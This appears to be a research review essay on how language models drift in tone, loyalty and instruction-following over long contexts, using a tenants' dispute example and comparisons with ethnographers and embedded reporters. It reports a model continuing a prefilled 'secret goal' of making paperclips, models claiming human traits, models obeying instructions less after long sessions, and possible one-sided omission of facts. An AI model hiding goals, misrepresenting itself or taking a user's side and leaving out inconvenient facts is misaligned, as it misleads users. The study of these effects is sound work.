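A reader of *the void* compared the model's position to co-writing a dialogue in which you have to play an alien called a xyzzy. You know its home planet, the climate there and some things that xyzzys often say. When the other character asks about the xyzzy's favourite video games, your notes don't cover this, so you invent an answer and build on it.

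The argument bears on drift because a model can take some of the missing details from its context. If training left a model's favourite programming language open, for example, a long coding session could supply it. A model may also have learned that it should be neutral but seen few examples of how a neutral assistant writes after reading 300 pages from one side. Models should then drift more in situations that training covered thinly. The results in *The Assistant Axis* are compatible with this, since models held steady in coding, a standard task for assistants, but drifted when users asked what it is like to be an AI. However, no one has measured how thoroughly training covered each subject.

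Marks and colleagues give better evidence that models use their pre-training text to fill gaps left by assistant training. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", it continued with "making paperclips", the goal of a dangerous machine in a well-known thought experiment. They think it very unlikely that post-training rewarded this goal. Claude models have also written as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tice and others in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave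 better.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, objected in his reply to *the void* that post-training far outweighs such influences. He imagines a model with only two possible characters, one good and one bad. More discussion of dangerous AI in the training texts might shift the odds between them by "a couple bits", but he argues that post-training exerts a pressure many orders of magnitude greater and so determines which character is more accessible.

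In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, the force of this objection depends on the starting value of b. Two bits multiply the odds by four, which adds about 1.4 to b. With the other values as before, the crossover would fall from 144 examples to 85 if b = −6, but only from 14,400 to about 13,700 if b = −60. Hubinger is therefore right if post-training leaves the alternatives extremely unlikely. In the small models that Bigelow and colleagues tested, fewer than 128 examples were enough to bring out even a psychopathic character, though they had selected characters for which this was true. We have no comparable measurements for the leading models of 2026.

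Another reader answered Hubinger that strong pressure isn't enough, because many different characters would behave well throughout training. Training can't select between characters that differ only in situations it never included. Likewise, an assistant may be fair because it keeps to its own standards or because its material has always been balanced, and its answers will be the same in either case until somebody gives it a one-sided file.

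Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training strengthens those that score well, may also change how much the model relies on its context. A commenter gave the example of a model that training has led to end every story with a wedding party. Such a model no longer has to infer from the text where the story is going, and can build toward the wedding instead. If training as an assistant has a similar effect, it would both set the starting odds and make the model less sensitive to evidence about who is speaking, which corresponds to a smaller γ. With b = −6, reducing γ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the crossover from 144 examples to 576. Training could also increase drift, for example by rewarding agreement with users.

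### Empty, or merely incomplete?

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that different models drift in different directions as they talk. If the Assistant were close to empty, they should drift wherever the conversation takes them. The researchers had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model, and converted each reply into numbers that represent its meaning and style. By this measure, debates between copies began in a shared region and then separated, with each model ending in its own region. This also happened when the models had no side to defend and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

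Models also differed in how much a partner changed them. Claude Haiku moved relatively little and drew other models towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. Post-training can evidently give a model a recognisable character that lasts through twenty turns of contrary talk. Drift doesn't always come from outside, though, since two copies of one model moved a long way from their opening while talking only to each other.

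However, an incomplete character can still be stable, because a model might fill the gaps in the same way every time. Ko and Geiping themselves see the essay's argument as a possible explanation for both drift and the regions where models settle. Their debates also differ from reading, because a debate partner argues back in response to what the model says, whereas the tenants' letters stay the same whatever it writes.

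Kind (2025) replies in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people are underspecified as well. They speak differently at work and among friends, and improvising actors invent whole characters as they go. Yet most people don't take on the tone and loyalties of the last long document they read, so being underspecified cannot by itself explain why a model does. Something else must keep people stable, and one candidate is a lasting memory of having been the same person before. A model in a new conversation has only its parameters and its context, and in the mediator's case the tenants' letters fill nearly all of the context.

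Developers have also begun to describe the assistant's character in more detail. Marks and colleagues describe Claude's constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for an AI, and nostalgebraist thinks that training on such a rich description is the right basic approach. If he is right about the cause, models with a more detailed character should drift less. Claude Haiku was steadier than GPT-4.1 nano, which fits this prediction, but the two models differ in many other ways.

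A reader of *the void* proposed training a model to be a real person who left a large body of writing, such as Abraham Lincoln, and scoring its replies by how well they match what he wrote. This would come closer to an answer because Lincoln's character is coherent, since one man produced all the evidence for it. If the Lincoln model read the tenants' file and drifted as much as an ordinary assistant built from the same pre-trained model, an unfinished character would not be the main cause of the drift. nostalgebraist once trained a model on his own blog, but that model was early and weak, and he says it was not a clean test.

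## Does the effect grow as the session gets longer?

Suppose the mediator gives the model only the first 150 pages of the tenants' file. Whether this makes the assessment more neutral depends on how drift develops as the context grows. If drift is an early step, the first few letters change the model's manner and the rest add almost nothing, so halving the file would not help. If drift has a threshold, as in the formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, the model changes little until enough evidence has accumulated, and 150 pages might not be enough. If drift is a steady slide, every page moves the model a little further. If drift is a bounded equilibrium, the model moves to a certain level and then fluctuates around it, returning after each disturbance.

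Researchers have reported all four patterns, but they measured different things, over lengths that ranged from eight exchanges to thousands of steps.

### Questions in copies of a session

Ding and colleagues studied the longest sessions. Their test, ContextEcho, uses 57 real work sessions donated by 29 people. Most are programming sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, and eight are research or writing sessions with the same tools. Each session contains between 28 and 2,484 user messages. An agent can take many steps per message, such as opening a file or running a test, so one session with 1,242 messages has 9,643 steps. The researchers used that session to compare 23 models from ten organisations.

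As described earlier, the researchers asked their questions in copies of the session, which they took here at 12 points. Their main results come from five questions about coding, such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each reply from 0 to 3. A reply that disclaimed personal preferences got a 3, while one that simply chose Python got a 0. The models also answered the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. The drift gap is the average difference between the two scores over the set of questions P:

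Δ = (1/|P|) Σ (score after filler − score after session)

If a model scores 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 after the filler and 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1 after the session, the differences are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the gap is their average, 0.8. A positive gap means the model sounds less like the usual assistant after real work than after filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of 0.83. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

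A model can have a small gap without sounding like an assistant. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored only 0.88 after the filler and 0.93 after the session. It already spoke freely about its preferences after meaningless text, so the session had little room to lower its score. This low starting score may partly explain the exception, which the researchers regard as an important open question.

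In September 2026 the researchers added three newer models. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap so far, at 1.20, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01. Opus 4.8 had a gap of 0.04 two months earlier, so newer models don't reliably have smaller gaps, even within one family.

### When the shift appears

To find out when the shift begins, the researchers looked more closely at the first 1,500 steps of the main session for four Anthropic models. The table gives the gap at six of the eight points they measured.

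| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | +0.72 | +0.76 | +0.92 | +0.12 |
| 1,500 | +0.84 | +0.60 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

The three models that shifted did most of their shifting by step 25, and the next 1,475 steps added little. Sonnet 4.6 may have a threshold between steps 5 and 25, but most of these figures have a margin of error of about ±0.4, so a quick, smooth rise would also fit them.

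The researchers then questioned Claude Sonnet 5 at ten evenly spaced checkpoints in each of the 57 sessions, and before and after each compaction. The gap was present at the first checkpoint and about 0.04 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. No single session showed a clear trend or a sudden jump, and compaction did not reliably reset the gap.

These flat curves are weaker evidence about length than they seem. In the main measurements, the model received a fixed window of about 30,000 characters (some 8,600 tokens) at each checkpoint instead of the whole session, so a later checkpoint meant later text but not more of it. When the test was repeated with the full history, the gap changed by only 0.01 from the beginning of a session to its end. However, the 95% confidence interval for that change runs from −0.17 to +0.18, and the average gap for Sonnet 5 was 0.165, so the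 gap could have doubled or vanished without the test detecting it.

The results from shuffled and unrelated sessions, mentioned earlier, also suggest that the shift happens early rather than growing steadily. After these sessions, Sonnet 5 scored within 0.02 points of its score after the real session. If the shift came from hours of shared work on one problem, shuffling or replacing that work should have weakened the effect. Any stretch of real agent work seems to be enough to produce it.

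Even meaningless text has a large effect. Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 points lower after real sessions than in a fresh chat, but only 0.20 points lower than after lorem ipsum, which suggests that meaningless text alone accounts for about 0.48 points. This report defines drift as the difference between a model with the context and the same model without it. By that definition, the drift is over three times as large as the comparison with filler indicates, and most of it is unrelated to what the sessions contained.

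### How far to trust the gap

Sonnet 5's average gap depends on which model grades the replies. Across graders from five model families, it ranged from −0.12 with a GPT model to +0.17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The consensus was 0.04, about 1% of the scale, so it is unclear whether long sessions noticeably change Sonnet 5's register.

The largest differences between models are more reliable. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 250 replies by Haiku 4.5 and found gaps of 0.82 and 0.90, respectively. Graders from all five families also placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. But only Sonnet 4.6 graded the September models, so no other grader has checked the figure of 1.20 for Opus 5.

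Some of the shift may come from models imitating a particular assistant. A Claude model did the work in the main session, so the 19 models from other companies were continuing replies that Claude had written. Claude Code sessions also shifted Sonnet 5 about twice as much as Codex sessions did. The researchers did not test all 23 models after long sessions of their own.

The questions also limit what the gap can show. In six models that drifted, the largest shifts came on questions about the relationship with the user, such as "Are we friends?", and the smallest on questions such as "What is your name?" None of the 25 questions tests how the model assesses the code it has worked on or the people it has worked with. A model that calls Python its favourite language has changed its register but may still find every bug. The mediator would need to know whether the model still mentions the key,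 and ContextEcho tests nothing like that.

### What the shift costs

The session did affect some practical tasks. In the single-command test described earlier, real sessions lowered obedience more than filler did, by 17.5 percentage points in Opus 4.1 and 52.9 in Haiku 4.5. In the main session, Opus 4.1's typical reply was 7.85 times as long as after filler, and Haiku's was 2.27 times as long. Opus 4.1 had the greater increase in length despite having no gap on the personal questions, so a model can drift on one measure of register while staying steady on another.

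In the one model the researchers examined closely, answers did not get worse in formats that left no choice of wording, such as a single yes or no.

The same context could also improve a model's work. The researchers stopped the main session at 25 points, each just before the agent used a tool, and asked three models to continue. They compared each model's tool call with the agent's actual call, including details such as which file it opened. The models matched these details better with the real session in context than with an equally long session on another task, by 0.15 to 0.22 on average. For Sonnet 4.6, the advantage was 0.32 when the preceding work belonged to the same task and 0.02 when it did not. The models presumably benefited from the file names and error messages in the context.

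That benefit is uncertain, because the comparison left out cases in which a model produced no usable tool call. When the researchers counted these as failures, the advantage remained statistically significant for only one of the three models. Still, the result is plausible. In the tenants' dispute, for example, a model that has read the 300 pages can identify which contractor came on which day, and removing the file to protect the model's tone would also remove those facts.

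### Is the instruction simply diluted?

An older explanation for drift predicts that length itself matters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One prompt might require answers only in French, and the other a joyful tone. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the reply obeyed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, obedience declined noticeably within the eight rounds.

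They suspected that the system prompt was losing its share of attention. For each new token, an attention head distributes weights over the tokens so far, and these weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is the sum of the weights α on its s tokens:

π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₛ

If an attention head spread its attention evenly over a context of t tokens, an instruction of s tokens would receive s/t of it. A 60-token instruction would receive 6% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.05% in one of 120,000.

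In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the measured share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next, whereas even spreading would make it fall with every token, whoever wrote it. The researchers proved for a simplified model that its own text stays close to the system prompt in the space of activations, while text from another speaker can introduce new directions that compete with the prompt. If this also holds for documents, the tenants' letters would weaken the instruction more than text of the same length by the model itself.

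Attention and obedience declined together, but the researchers presented a causal link only as a hypothesis. Dilution also doesn't explain why the models gradually began to follow the other speaker's instruction as well. A weakened instruction to answer in French would not by itself make a model joyful, so the model must also have been picking up its partner's manner.

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, gave four Gemma and Llama models a rule, such as answering in bullet points or never using the letter "y". They then checked whether the last reply still followed the rule after up to 50 turns of questions and answers or everyday dialogue. In one version, they edited all earlier assistant replies to follow the rule. In another, every earlier reply broke it, and in a third, they left the replies unchanged.

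Models generally followed the rule less often as conversations grew. They followed it most often when the assistant's earlier replies had always followed it, and far less often when those replies had always broken it. The earlier replies had a larger effect in longer conversations. At 50 turns, the three question-and-answer versions had almost the same average length, between 4,693 and 4,865 tokens, and each began with the rule, so dilution by length alone would have weakened the rule's effect about equally in all three.

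The result comes from older models and short texts, but it is relevant to how the mediator uses a model. If the model reads the letters in the file one at a time and takes notes on each, every one-sided note becomes an example for the next. The number of one-sided notes may therefore matter more than the number of pages.

### Does drift settle down?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at an equilibrium instead of continuing to grow. They compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which stood in for ideal behaviour. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal tone while the user asked for an increasingly casual one. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. The conversations lasted about eight to ten turns.

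At each turn, the researchers compared the probabilities that the two models gave to possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y))

Here q is the tested model's probability for token y, and p is GPT-4.1's. If the tested model gives two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and GPT-4.1 gives each 0.5, then D = 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. D is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

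The divergence went up and down but did not keep rising. The researchers then fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall after it has been high. The researchers take this as a sign of a force that pulls the model back to an equilibrium at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task, a was 15.507 and b was −1.049, so the equilibrium was about 14.8.

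b can be negative without a restoring force. High rolls of a die also tend to be followed by lower ones, even though the die has no memory. The average roll is 3.5, so the expected change is −2.5 after a 6 and +2.5 after a 1. Fitting the same line to many rolls would give a = 3.5, b = −1 and an "equilibrium" of 3.5. Without reminders, the three estimates of b in the rewriting task were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43, close to the −1 that random variation around a constant level would produce. The data therefore support a roughly constant level over a few turns, but they don't support the claim that a force restores it.

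One fitted line is inconsistent with an equilibrium. In the formula, each turn multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by 1 + b, so the process settles only if b is between −2 and 0. With reminders, the estimate of b for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which, taken literally, would make the swings grow by 44% every turn.

The choice of GPT-4.1 as the reference is a larger problem, because it read the same conversation as the tested model. If both drifted in the same direction, the divergence between them could have stayed the same. For example, if two models both took on the tenants' view of the dispute, this measure could show no drift. Two different models also give different probabilities before any drift occurs. A constant divergence therefore does not show that a model has stopped changing relative to its own behaviour without the context.

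### Attractor states in debates

In June 2026, Ko and Geiping reported a different kind of settling in the 20-turn debates described earlier. They use the term "attractor" for the typical style that two copies of a model end up in. As a precedent, they cite Anthropic's report that over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols.

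When two different models debated, each could pull the other towards its own usual endpoint. The researchers represented every final reply as a list of 384 numbers and measured the pull on model A from model B as

α = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

In this formula, s_A and s_B are where models A and B end up when debating copies of themselves, and m is where A ends up when debating B. α is 0 if A ends up at s_A and 1 if it reaches s_B. Averaged over partners, α was 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.266 for Claude Haiku. The endpoints of two different models were on average 23.6% closer together after they debated each other than after they debated copies of themselves. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended up 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash moved very slightly apart.

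Models moved towards their partners, but they also moved sideways, away from the line between the two endpoints, by about 0.7 to 0.9 of the length of that line. Some of this sideways movement is probably ordinary variation between replies, but a model that talks to another for a long time does not simply become a mixture of the two.

Models also picked up recognisable habits from each other, such as the flattery typical of GPT-4o mini. After each turn, the models filled in a questionnaire about their position. Some moved towards neutrality, and some GPT models that had to oppose a proposal came to support it. But a model can adopt a partner's style without adopting its position. Grok's language came to resemble its opponent's, yet Grok kept its strong support throughout.

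Ko and Geiping's main measure uses only the last reply, so it shows that models end up in reproducible states after 20 turns, but not that they would stay there for another 20. The debates also have no equivalent of the tenants' file, which has one fixed style and no attractor of its own.

### A role that keeps fading

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, found the clearest case of models steadily drifting from an assigned role. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with symptoms of ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four models rated the symptoms visible in those turns from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without any reminder, the average rating fell from 27.5 after turn 4 to 7.6 after turn 28.

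The score fell by about eight points between the first two ratings and then by about 2.4 points with each later rating. It was still falling at the end, so the researchers could not say whether it would level off.

Part of the decline may be natural. Somebody who has just told a friend about a forgotten assignment has less reason to mention it again ten minutes later, and the raters, who saw only the latest four turns, may have missed the first mention. Rating real students in the same way would show how much of the decline is natural. But reminders slowed the decline, which suggests that the models were also drifting out of character.

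Leins and colleagues do not think their result contradicts the equilibrium that Dongre and colleagues reported. They compared a role later in a conversation with the same role at the start, whereas Dongre and colleagues compared one model with another. They also suggest that a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard keeps hearing about keyboards, so the conversation itself reminds the customer of the goal. A friend asking about school need not mention the student's symptoms. The mediator's file would help even less, because nothing in the association's letters reminds the model to be neutral.

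### Different measures, different curves

| Research | What it measured | Length | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Register, through personal questions | Up to 9,643 steps | Early step, then level or slightly down |
| Ko and Geiping | Style and meaning of debate replies | 20 turns | Movement to a typical endpoint |
| Geng and colleagues | Political opinions after reading | 5,000 to 80,000 tokens | Rising for two books, mostly flat for two |
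| Bigelow and colleagues | Answers in a given character | Up to 128 examples | Threshold |
| Li and colleagues | Adherence to a system prompt | 8 rounds | Decline |
| Robinette and colleagues | Adherence to a verifiable rule | Up to 50 turns | Decline that depends on earlier replies |
| Leins and colleagues | Expression of an assigned role | 28 turns | Fast, then slower decline |
| Dongre and colleagues | Distance from GPT-4.1 | 8 to 10 turns | Roughly constant level |

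Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies used contexts of different lengths. The longest conversations that Robinette and colleagues used contain fewer than 5,000 tokens on average, while Ding and colleagues usually gave the model a window of about 8,600 tokens. If a model changes quickly at first and slowly later, a short experiment will show it changing and a long one will show it holding steady.

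Averaging can also hide a threshold. If each of 200 conversations lost its assigned role abruptly, but at a different turn, the average would still decline smoothly. Ding and colleagues plotted all 57 sessions separately and saw no jumps, but the averages from Li and colleagues and from Leins and colleagues could hide many.

The result also depends on the starting point. Ding and colleagues measured how far a model moves from its default manner, and Leins and colleagues measured how far it moves from an assigned role. As an assigned role fades, the model may return to its default, so the same model can become more like the usual assistant in one experiment and less like it in another. *The Assistant Axis* may have found models steady during coding partly because its researchers tracked activations while the models were coding, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about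 feelings and preferences.

A model's opinions may keep changing as the session gets longer because further pages can contain new arguments, a reason that doesn't apply to tone. Its actions may take longer still to change, as they did in Geng and colleagues' persuasion task.

For the mediator, halving the file would therefore probably have little effect on the tone of the assessment, because the tone may change within the first few letters. It might have more effect on the model's view of who is at fault, although the evidence would justify some of that change. Nobody seems to have counted how many facts damaging to one side a model leaves out after 5, 50 and 300 pages, so how loyalty changes with length remains unknown.

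## How do ethnographers come to share their subjects' view?

A model has only the tenants' letters, whereas an ethnographer would go to the association's meetings and perhaps rent a flat in the building. This method, participant observation, involves taking part in a group's daily life, often for months or years, while keeping a record of it. Becker (1958), in *Problems of inference and proof in participant observation*, notes that sociologists mostly use it to understand one particular organisation or problem.

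### Why the method requires closeness

Early anthropologists held that a researcher could study a society only from inside. *Participant Observation*, a textbook chapter, gives the practical reason that people go about their business as usual only once they are used to the observer. The observer must therefore build rapport, learn the language or dialect, and know when to laugh at a joke.

Members of a group rarely explain what all of them already know. The philosopher Alfred Schutz described how a group's customs, laws and habits seem almost automatic to its members, while a stranger has to work them out. *Doing Ethnography* (2013) presents Schutz's stranger as a model for the ethnographer. But ethnographers succeed by learning the customs until these come easily, and then they no longer have the stranger's reason to ask about them.

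Schwartz and Schwartz (1955), in *Problems in Participant Observation*, argue that observers inevitably become involved with their subjects, whether they take an active part or only watch. This involvement can range from sympathy to serious distortion, depending mainly on the observer's experience, awareness and personality.

### "Going native" and over-rapport

Ethnographers have traditionally called losing all distance from their subjects "going native". The phrase comes from colonial speech, where it was usually a disapproving description of Europeans who took up the customs of colonised people. It implies that the researcher comes from the more powerful society and that moving towards the less powerful one is a kind of decline. It also does not fit a researcher who belonged to the group from the start.

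Anthropologists recommended closeness before the warning became standard in textbooks. Bronisław Malinowski, whose long stay in the Trobriand Islands became a model for fieldwork, wrote in *Argonauts of the Western Pacific* (1922) that the ethnographer's goal was to grasp the native's point of view. He advised fieldworkers to sometimes put the notebook aside and join in.

S. M. Miller studied local trade union leaders, who trusted him with delicate information about how their union worked. In *The Participant Observer and "Over-Rapport"* (1952), he reported that he then dropped some lines of inquiry because close questions about the leaders' basic attitudes would have caused conflict. He could not easily become more distant either, since that would have made them distrust him.

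*Political Activist as Participant Observer* (Thorne, 1979) cites Miller among the writers who caution against too much involvement, commitment or rapport. Over-rapport is narrower than going native. It can stop researchers from asking questions even if their opinions have not changed. In the tenants' case, an ethnographer who needs the association's chair to let them into meetings might avoid asking why he had the key to the boiler room. A model reading the file has no such access to protect, so over-rapport in this sense cannot explain why it might not mention the key. A model's relationship with its user is a closer parallel, because training can reward the model for agreeing with the user.

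### Whyte in Cornerville

William Foote Whyte was in his early twenties when he began studying Boston's North End, a poor Italian-American district that he called Cornerville. He published the results as *Street Corner Society* in 1943 and added an appendix about his fieldwork in 1955.

Whyte writes that he started as a non-participating observer and, as people accepted him, became almost a non-observing participant. He credits this description to the sociologist Robert Johnson, who had applied it to his own fieldwork. Whyte was getting a feel for life in Cornerville, but he had begun to take for granted what his friends there did. He told Peter Blanck in a 1983 interview (*Master's Series on Field Research*) that he was 18 months into the study before he had much sense of what it was about.

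According to Five Books' *Street Corner Society*, he also started swearing to fit in with the men he was studying. Doc, the leader of the street-corner group he had joined, told him off, expecting more of a Harvard man.

Whyte's framing changed without his trying. He bowled with the group on Saturday nights and thought of it as recreation. Before the last match of the season, he heard Doc and two friends predict the order the men would finish in. The prediction made no impression on him at first, because he had made the same one himself. Then he wondered why the expected order matched the men's standing in the group, even though one of the lower-ranking men was an excellent baseball player. The men finished almost exactly as predicted, and Whyte concluded that the group's structure affected how well each man played. By then he had failed to record months of scores that he could easily have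 written down.

While observing a state senator's campaign, Whyte also voted more than once in the same election. When officials challenged one of his votes, he swore he had not already voted. He writes that he hardly felt guilty until he thought the police would arrest him, and that he had simply gone along with the campaign. He had no strong personal tie to the senator's organisation, and he learned nothing useful for his research. So a fieldworker can act for one side without feeling much loyalty to it.

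These stories come from Whyte's memory, which he found could be wrong. In an early draft, he wrote that he had worked out the structure of a local club before a crisis over its election. When he reread his notes, he found that he had had only a rough impression at the time, and he called his earlier version a retrospective falsification. His story of gradual immersion may also be tidier than the events were. The researcher W. A. Marianne Boelen interviewed people in the North End decades later and argued that the book gave a distorted picture of the district. Whyte rejected the criticism, and a former corner boy who had worked as his assistant also published a response.

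### Interpretive drift

In *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989), the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studied mostly educated, middle-class people in England who practised magic. She joined their groups and took part in their rituals. She wanted to explain how people who began with no unusual beliefs came to find magic convincing. She called the process interpretive drift, a slow and often unacknowledged shift in how people interpret events as they become involved in an activity.

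Luhrmann describes three loosely connected changes:

- **Interpretation:** newcomers learn new categories and assumptions, notice different patterns and count different events as evidence.
- **Experience:** rituals, meditation and visualisation produce vivid images, moods and dreams, which seem to call for an explanation in magical terms.
- **Rationalisation:** practitioners find ways to defend what they do, for example by arguing that magic belongs to a separate level of reality or is true as metaphor.

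These changes overlap and reinforce one another, though they are often called stages. They have a rough order because practice usually comes before the arguments for it. *Do Ideas Create Realities?*, a review of the book in The American Conservative, summarises it as people stumbling on new ways of living and then composing an ideology to justify them.

The first change can lead to belief. Suppose someone performs a ritual for success at work every week for 20 weeks, and each week has a 30% chance of bringing a welcome surprise at work, with or without the ritual. They can expect about six apparent successes. By Bayes' theorem, none of these should change the odds that magic works, because each was just as likely without the ritual. But a person who has learned to look for signs may count the six successes and forget the other 14 weeks.

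Luhrmann went through part of the process herself. The American Conservative reports that she began to think in magical terms, that mythological images filled her dreams, and that she felt "vital and electric" after rituals. But she did not come to endorse magic, largely because "I stood to lose credibility and career by adherence." Her commitments outside the group helped keep her from avowing belief, even though her interpretation and experience had changed. This is one person's account of herself, and fear for one's career is not evidence that magic is false. Still, it shows why asking people what they believe can miss much of the change.

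Tests of language models may face a similar problem, because a model that denies taking the tenants' side may still have adopted the association's idea of which facts count as evidence. A tester could check by giving it a new document, such as a caretaker's log, and asking which entries matter to the dispute. The comparison is limited because Luhrmann's practitioners changed over months or years and stayed changed after leaving a ritual, while a model normally starts each new conversation afresh.

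### Reporters who lived with soldiers

Accounts such as Whyte's and Luhrmann's cannot show how the same observer would have seen things from outside. Journalism offers a rough comparison. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American military embedded more than 600 reporters in its units. Each lived and travelled with one unit and could not switch to another. *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, published in Contexts, notes that officials praised the programme for the access it gave to soldiers' lives, while critics considered it restrictive and saw it as a way to build public support for the war.

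In *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (2004), Pfau, Haigh and colleagues expected embedding to affect news stories because reporters might come to like the soldiers and absorb the unit's values, and might also lose sight of the wider war. The researchers analysed 291 articles from four large American newspapers, covering the first five days each of the invasion of Iraq, the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and the ground offensive in the 1991 Gulf War.

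They rated each article's tone towards the military on six seven-point scales, such as bad to good. They also used a five-point scale to rate how episodic its framing was, meaning how much it presented the war through individual people and events instead of the broader context. The table shows the average ratings.

| Measure | Embedded | Not embedded | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
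| Episodic framing (1 to 5) | 4.56 | 2.82 | 3.60 |

Embedded reporters also portrayed individual soldiers more favourably than non-embedded reporters did, but the two groups differed most in framing. The gap in ratings was about 1.4 within-group standard deviations for framing and about 1.0 for tone.

These figures do not show that embedded reporters lost critical distance. The midpoint of the tone scale is 4, so their articles were slightly favourable on average, while other reporters' articles were slightly unfavourable and further from the midpoint. To know which group was more accurate, we would need an independent record of how the military behaved. The difference in framing can also be explained without sympathy, because a reporter who travels with one unit can describe it in detail but sees little of the rest of the war. Similarly, a model given only the association's papers may give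 a narrow account of the dispute without favouring the tenants.

The comparison has several other weaknesses:

- Nobody assigned reporters to units at random. Editors may have sent different kinds of reporters, and those who accepted may have been more sympathetic to the military from the start.
- Embedded reporters saw different events from those who covered the war from elsewhere, and they depended on soldiers for their safety.
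- Four members of the military's public affairs staff rated the articles. They agreed closely with one another, but they may have shared a view of what counts as favourable.
- The raters identified embedded reporters from the articles themselves, so they could not rate the tone without clues to who had written them.
- The three groups contain 283 articles on framing, almost the whole collection from all three wars. The non-embedded group therefore seems to include articles from 1991 and 2001, although the researchers describe a comparison within coverage of Iraq.

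They also found that newspaper coverage of the Iraq invasion was no more favourable overall than coverage of the two earlier wars. *A comparison of embedded and nonembedded print coverage of the U.S. invasion*, by Haigh, Pfau and colleagues, extended the work to the occupation that followed and again found significant differences in tone. That makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to chance in five unusual days, but the differences could still reflect which reporters became embedded.

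A stronger test would follow the same reporters before, during and after an assignment, and have people who did not know the purpose of the research rate the reporters' articles. Even that test could not compare the same reporter in the same week of war with and without a unit. The retelling test described earlier allows the equivalent comparison for a language model.

### Does involvement prevent criticism?

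The sociologist Gary Alan Fine argues that ethnographers should stay detached from the people they study. He accepts that complete neutrality is impossible but thinks researchers too often become advocates for their subjects. Many choose a group because they admire it or want to help it. Once they make friends there, criticizing the group feels like betrayal, and they also believe they owe it something for letting them in. In Fine's research on youth baseball, some of the boys who helped him most made racist and sexist remarks. He was tempted to leave the remarks out to protect the boys, but he included them.

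Fine also warns that detached researchers can become so suspicious that they treat everything a group says about itself as naive or dishonest. He therefore combines detachment with what he calls epistemic generosity. This means assuming that people are as wise as the researcher and have reasons for what they do, and doubting one's own view as much as theirs. An ethnographer who followed this advice would report that the association's chair had the key, then ask why. Perhaps someone had broken into the boiler room the year before. That would make his behaviour understandable, but it would not change the fact that the contractor found the door locked.

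Some feminist methodologists reject the idea that critical analysis requires detachment. One asked graduate researchers why going native was taboo, and most answered that personal involvement prevents the detachment needed for criticism. She replied that if this were true, nobody could think critically about anything in their own life, yet many people do. Women who do feminist research are "natives" when they study women's lives, and they still challenge both those lives and the category "women".

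This is a good argument against treating involvement as disqualifying, but it does not show that involvement does no harm. Fine could answer that people can criticise their friends but do so less often. The two positions are also partly about different things. Critical distance requires outside standards, which an insider can have. A feminist brings them from feminism, just as a tenant who is also an accountant could find mistakes in the association's books. Someone who joins a group and adopts its standards as their only ones lacks that distance, even if they are no closer to its members than the feminist is.

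How much involvement is reasonable also depends on the setting. Thorne took part in the movement against military conscription in the late 1960s while studying it, and argues that general advice to seek "a moderate dose of involvement" overlooks that neutrality is possible only in some settings and that researchers become involved in different ways.

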